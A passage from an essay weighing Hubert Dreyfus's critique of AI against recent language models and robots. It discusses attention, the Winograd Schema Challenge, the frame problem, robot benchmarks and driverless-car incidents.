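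Both sides may soon have useful evidence. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will rise from 27 hours to reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028. If the doubling time is twice as long, it will reach that level in summer 2030. Completing year-long programming tasks half the time would not by itself make a machine superintelligent by the definition used here, because it might be no better than people at most other things.

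## Do language models and robots answer Dreyfus?

Dreyfus died in 2017, before language models could hold much of a conversation, but he had been quite specific about what digital computers would fail at. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, goes back to a table in the 1965 RAND paper that divides intelligent activities into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
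|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Looking up words in a dictionary, getting through a maze by trial and error | Yes |
| Simple formal | Games small enough to count out, proofs by fixed rules | Yes |
| Complex formal | Chess and Go, finding regularities in patterns | Only in part |
| Nonformal | Understanding language in context, recognising distorted patterns, open-ended problems | No, in principle |

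Computers now beat everyone at chess and Go, so the abilities left to test are those in the last row: working out what an ambiguous remark means, noticing what matters in a situation nobody has prepared the machine for, and handling physical things skilfully. Dreyfus thought people can do these things because they have bodies and needs. If a machine with neither a body nor needs does them as well as people do, he was wrong to think both are necessary. If it fails, that is weaker evidence for him, because the cause may be something simpler, such as a poor camera.

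*Dreyfus on AI* (Sharkey, 2023) quotes one of Dreyfus's examples of ambiguity. "Stay near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one astronaut says it to another on the moon. Language models handle this ambiguity easily, though nobody has given them a rule for "near".

### How a language model handles context

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. Its basic task is to predict the next word. For example, the text "The curry is hot, so wait until I've fetched the yoghurt. The curry must be very" could continue with "spicy" or "warm".

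To choose, the network compares the list of numbers at the end of the text with a list for each earlier word. It multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, which gives each word a score, s. It then turns the scores into weights:

weight of word i = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all the words)

Suppose the scores are 3 for "yoghurt", 2 for "curry", 1 for "wait" and 0 for "fetched". If we ignore the other words, the weights are 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. The network mixes information from the earlier words in these proportions and adds the result to the numbers at the end of the text, which makes "spicy" more likely. A large model makes many such comparisons in each of dozens of layers. In the later layers, the numbers for "hot" already reflect that it follows "curry".

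The network learns the scores during training, without anyone choosing them. It predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts its connections to make the correct word more likely. People often mention yoghurt when they write about very spicy food, so connections that give "yoghurt" a high weight in a sentence like this one reduce the error. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes such networks as internalising thousands of contexts in which people use a concept, far more than anyone could store in rules or frames.

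A language model avoids the regress that arose with Minsky's frames. It gives every word some weight and does the same arithmetic whatever the subject, so it needs no further rule for deciding which rule applies.

All of this fits Dreyfus's diagnosis of symbolic AI very well. Engineers got computers to handle context only after they stopped trying to write down what people know. The inside of a trained network also looks much as he would have expected. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus discussed a small network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships, and observed that most of its nodes didn't correspond to any feature people would recognise.

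A language model can identify which kind of "hot" a speaker means, even though it has never been hungry or burned its mouth. This counts against the Dreyfus brothers' suggestion that a network might need human feelings and a humanlike body before it could generalise as we do.

### The trophy and the suitcase

The best-known test of this kind of ambiguity is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. One of his examples is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A reader has to say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and colleagues, tells the test's history. Davis wrote most of its sentences.

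Levesque ruled out sentences that a program could solve by word association. He would reject "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast," for example, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test also used only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picked the nearest noun would therefore be right half the time, no better than guessing.

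At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives 57.1 percent as the first better-than-chance score, in 2018, on a set of 285 sentences. A program guessing at random would score between about 44 and 56 percent on such a set 95 percent of the time, so this was a very small advance. Scores then rose to 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November. The successful programs were neural networks trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on similar questions about pronouns.

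The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the test without getting any closer to understanding language. Kocijan and his coauthors think he was right, and that solving these sentences doesn't show that a program has common sense. That seems fair for a test of a few hundred sentences. But the method was less narrow than Hofstadter expected. Most of the networks' training had nothing to do with pronouns, and larger networks that learned from text in much the same way went on to do many other things.

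The test also makes the problem of relevance easier than it is in life, because whoever wrote the question had already narrowed what is relevant to a trophy and a suitcase.

### When nobody has described the scene

Any written test has this limitation to some degree. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turns the frame problem into a written prompt. The frame problem is the old puzzle of how a system acting in a changing world can keep track of what stays the same without checking everything. But a prompt can mention only a few facts, and its author tends to choose the ones that matter. For example, someone who writes that a toddler in a kitchen is asking for a knife has already picked out the two most important things in the room.

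In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five of Anthropic's Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as scenes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled the robot. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to bring out failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it would happen in a real home.

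The comparison with the written version suggests that the knife result comes mostly from a failure to recognize the situation, since the model nearly always does the right thing once somebody has put the situation into words. Dreyfus's account of needs roughly suggests a different explanation, that the model doesn't care about the child. The experiment therefore supports Dreyfus on how hard it is to judge relevance, but gives little support to his view that needs are what machines are missing.

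The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that, in a test called RoboColiseum, four leading general-purpose models did better than specialised robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial a model correctly identified a cooking pot and then gripped it very awkwardly. This failure is even more Heideggerian, because to Heidegger, someone who can name a pot but doesn't know how to pick it up has hardly understood what a pot is. But when the testers added an instruction to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot properly with both hands, so the model could use the know-how once prompted.

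*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues that current neural networks still face the frame problem. The robot results are consistent with this if it means that machines often miss what matters in a scene. They don't show that the problem is insoluble, and the gap between the written and simulated versions suggests that better vision would solve much of it.

### Parts bins, laundry and freeways

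Robots now do some physical work well. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that it succeeded 96 percent of the time at packing car parts in a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a humanoid robot took metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the production line needed them and put them in the matching containers. It did this on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, but DeepMind didn't report the number of trials.

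This is real skill, though a bin of brackets presents few unexpected situations. The robot also may not be reliable enough for a factory. If the 96 percent refers to single brackets, it gets 40 wrong in every thousand. Results on other tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 0 percent with the earlier model to 93 percent for closing the lid of a toolbox, but to only 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

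A language model can also control a robot directly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested several models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then got ten scored attempts at each task, in rooms that were new to it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and the next best model succeeded in 43.

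GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no robot got any laundry into the washing machine. These results fit Dreyfus's argument, since the models were good at tasks with a definite answer and very bad at a chore that many six-year-olds can do. Still, five practice attempts are very few compared with a child's years of handling soft and slippery things, so the laundry results don't tell us much about where the limits are.

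Progress has been fast, too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system could do at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. General language models took the top two places, ahead of every program designed for robots. This is a problem for Dreyfus's argument, because these models learned mainly from text and images made by people, not from living in a body. But Playground also finds that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. Predictions about robots also have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a South Korean minister who said in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

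A comparison of methods does give Dreyfus some support. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov 2026) describes an experiment with a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that supplies training data. When the earlier GPT-6 Astra controlled the arms directly from camera images, it picked out the right object 90 percent of the time. When it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded only 25 percent of the time, even though the test was easier. The experiment was small, but Dreyfus would have predicted the result, because a list of movements drawn up in advance is a poor substitute for responding to what is actually there.

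A machine can drive well in general and still misread an unusual situation. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. A human driver who had never seen patrol cars do this would probably still guess that the officers wanted everyone to stay behind them.

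Yet by Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The cars have no fear of being hurt, but on this measure they drive more safely than people who do. Human drivers make strange mistakes too, often because they are tired or looking at a phone. The cars' mistakes support Dreyfus only if they come from something that more data and better design can't fix. One suspension can't settle that, but his case would be much stronger if the same kind of mistake persisted for many years.

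### Borrowed know-how

Some philosophers sympathetic to Dreyfus think language models succeed because they borrow know-how from people with bodies. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, trace the idea to chess. Dreyfus had considered several ways for a computer to play well. It could check every possibility, but that would take far too long. It could use a mathematical shortcut, like the one that always wins the matchstick game nim, but chess doesn't seem to have one. Or programmers could write down the rules of thumb that experts use, but Dreyfus thought experts' skill doesn't consist of rules.

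Deep Blue did a lot of counting out, but it also used a method Dreyfus hadn't thought of. It stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position from one of them came up, the program looked up what the grandmaster had played and how the game had ended, and gave extra credit to moves that had worked. The grandmasters never had to explain their moves, so none of their skill was lost in turning it into rules.

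Language models do something similar with writing. In 2023 Durt, Froese and Fuchs argued that much of the meaning of language lies in common patterns of use, and that a model can pick up these patterns without any experience of its own. On this view, human bodies and needs are still essential, but their influence came earlier, when people wrote the text that models learn from.

This is probably the best defence of Dreyfus now available, and it explains a lot. But it gives up the claim that matters most for superintelligence, that a machine needs a body like ours, because it accepts that a machine can borrow what it needs from us. This borrowing can't just be copying, since an AI model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had managed to prove alone.

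The idea implies that models should do worst where people have left few records of what they know. The dishwasher results fit this prediction very well, since people write plenty about which rack the plates go in but hardly anything about how to turn your wrist as you lower one. But the prediction applies only to machines that learn from human records. A robot that practises for long enough makes its own records, as did programs that learned Go by playing against themselves.

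### Caring, judgment and being in the world

Other followers of Dreyfus accept that the machines perform well but say that something is still missing. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which applies Heidegger to machine learning, concedes that history "proved him partially wrong on the engineering". It objects that a network calculates relevance, with the kind of multiplication described above, but doesn't care about it. It adds that models can handle uncertainty, which can be expressed as a probability, but not ambiguity, which calls for judgment by someone with something at stake. But the model gives the same answer about the curry whether or not it cares, so as it stands this is a claim about understanding. The claim would become testable if the paper named a mistake that only an indifferent machine would make.

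Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), reach a similar conclusion about systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. They think these systems have come closer to disproving Dreyfus on common sense and ethics but haven't fully done so. In their example, a driverless car that hits a pole to avoid a person seems to make an ethical choice, but they think it only carries out its programming. The car would behave the same way in either case, so no crash test could settle the disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) is right that high performance doesn't imply consciousness, but the definition of superintelligence used here doesn't require consciousness.

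Sharkey partly blames Dreyfus for the confusion. He thinks Dreyfus paid too little attention to consciousness and so became too receptive to neural networks, which in Sharkey's view reduce intelligence to electrical events. If he is right, philosophers who want to say that a very capable network still isn't intelligent will have to find their main argument outside Dreyfus's work.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning" from "judgment", a distinction that falls partly on each side of this line. Reckoning is the kind of calculation that computers already do extremely well. Judgment is thinking by a thinker who is committed to getting the world right and knows that its picture of the world may be mistaken. Whether a machine is really committed to anything is a question about understanding. But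 a machine without judgment should also tend to trust its own picture when the evidence contradicts it, and we can look for that tendency.

RoboColiseum gives a small example of a failure caused by a lack of memory. A model succeeded in all four arrangements of the blocks when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when the testers removed the record. Without it, the model picked up a block and then kept trying the same failed way of putting it down.

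The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland made the boldest prediction. In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), he revived Dreyfus's argument that computers are not in the world, because they have no body, childhood or culture. He concluded that AGI is impossible in principle, and that successes such as computer Go were examples of narrow AI. He thus predicts something we could observe, that machines will never match the breadth of human abilities.

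No machine has yet matched that breadth, so Fjelland's prediction still stands. But he wrote before ChatGPT, and language models have since become good at many things that he and Dreyfus expected to require a human upbringing, such as taking a hint. The physical side of his claim is now easier to test. We could ask a robot to tidy up after dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, with a family it has never met. If robots were still bad at this after decades of practice and with excellent cameras and hands, Fjelland's explanation would deserve much more weight.
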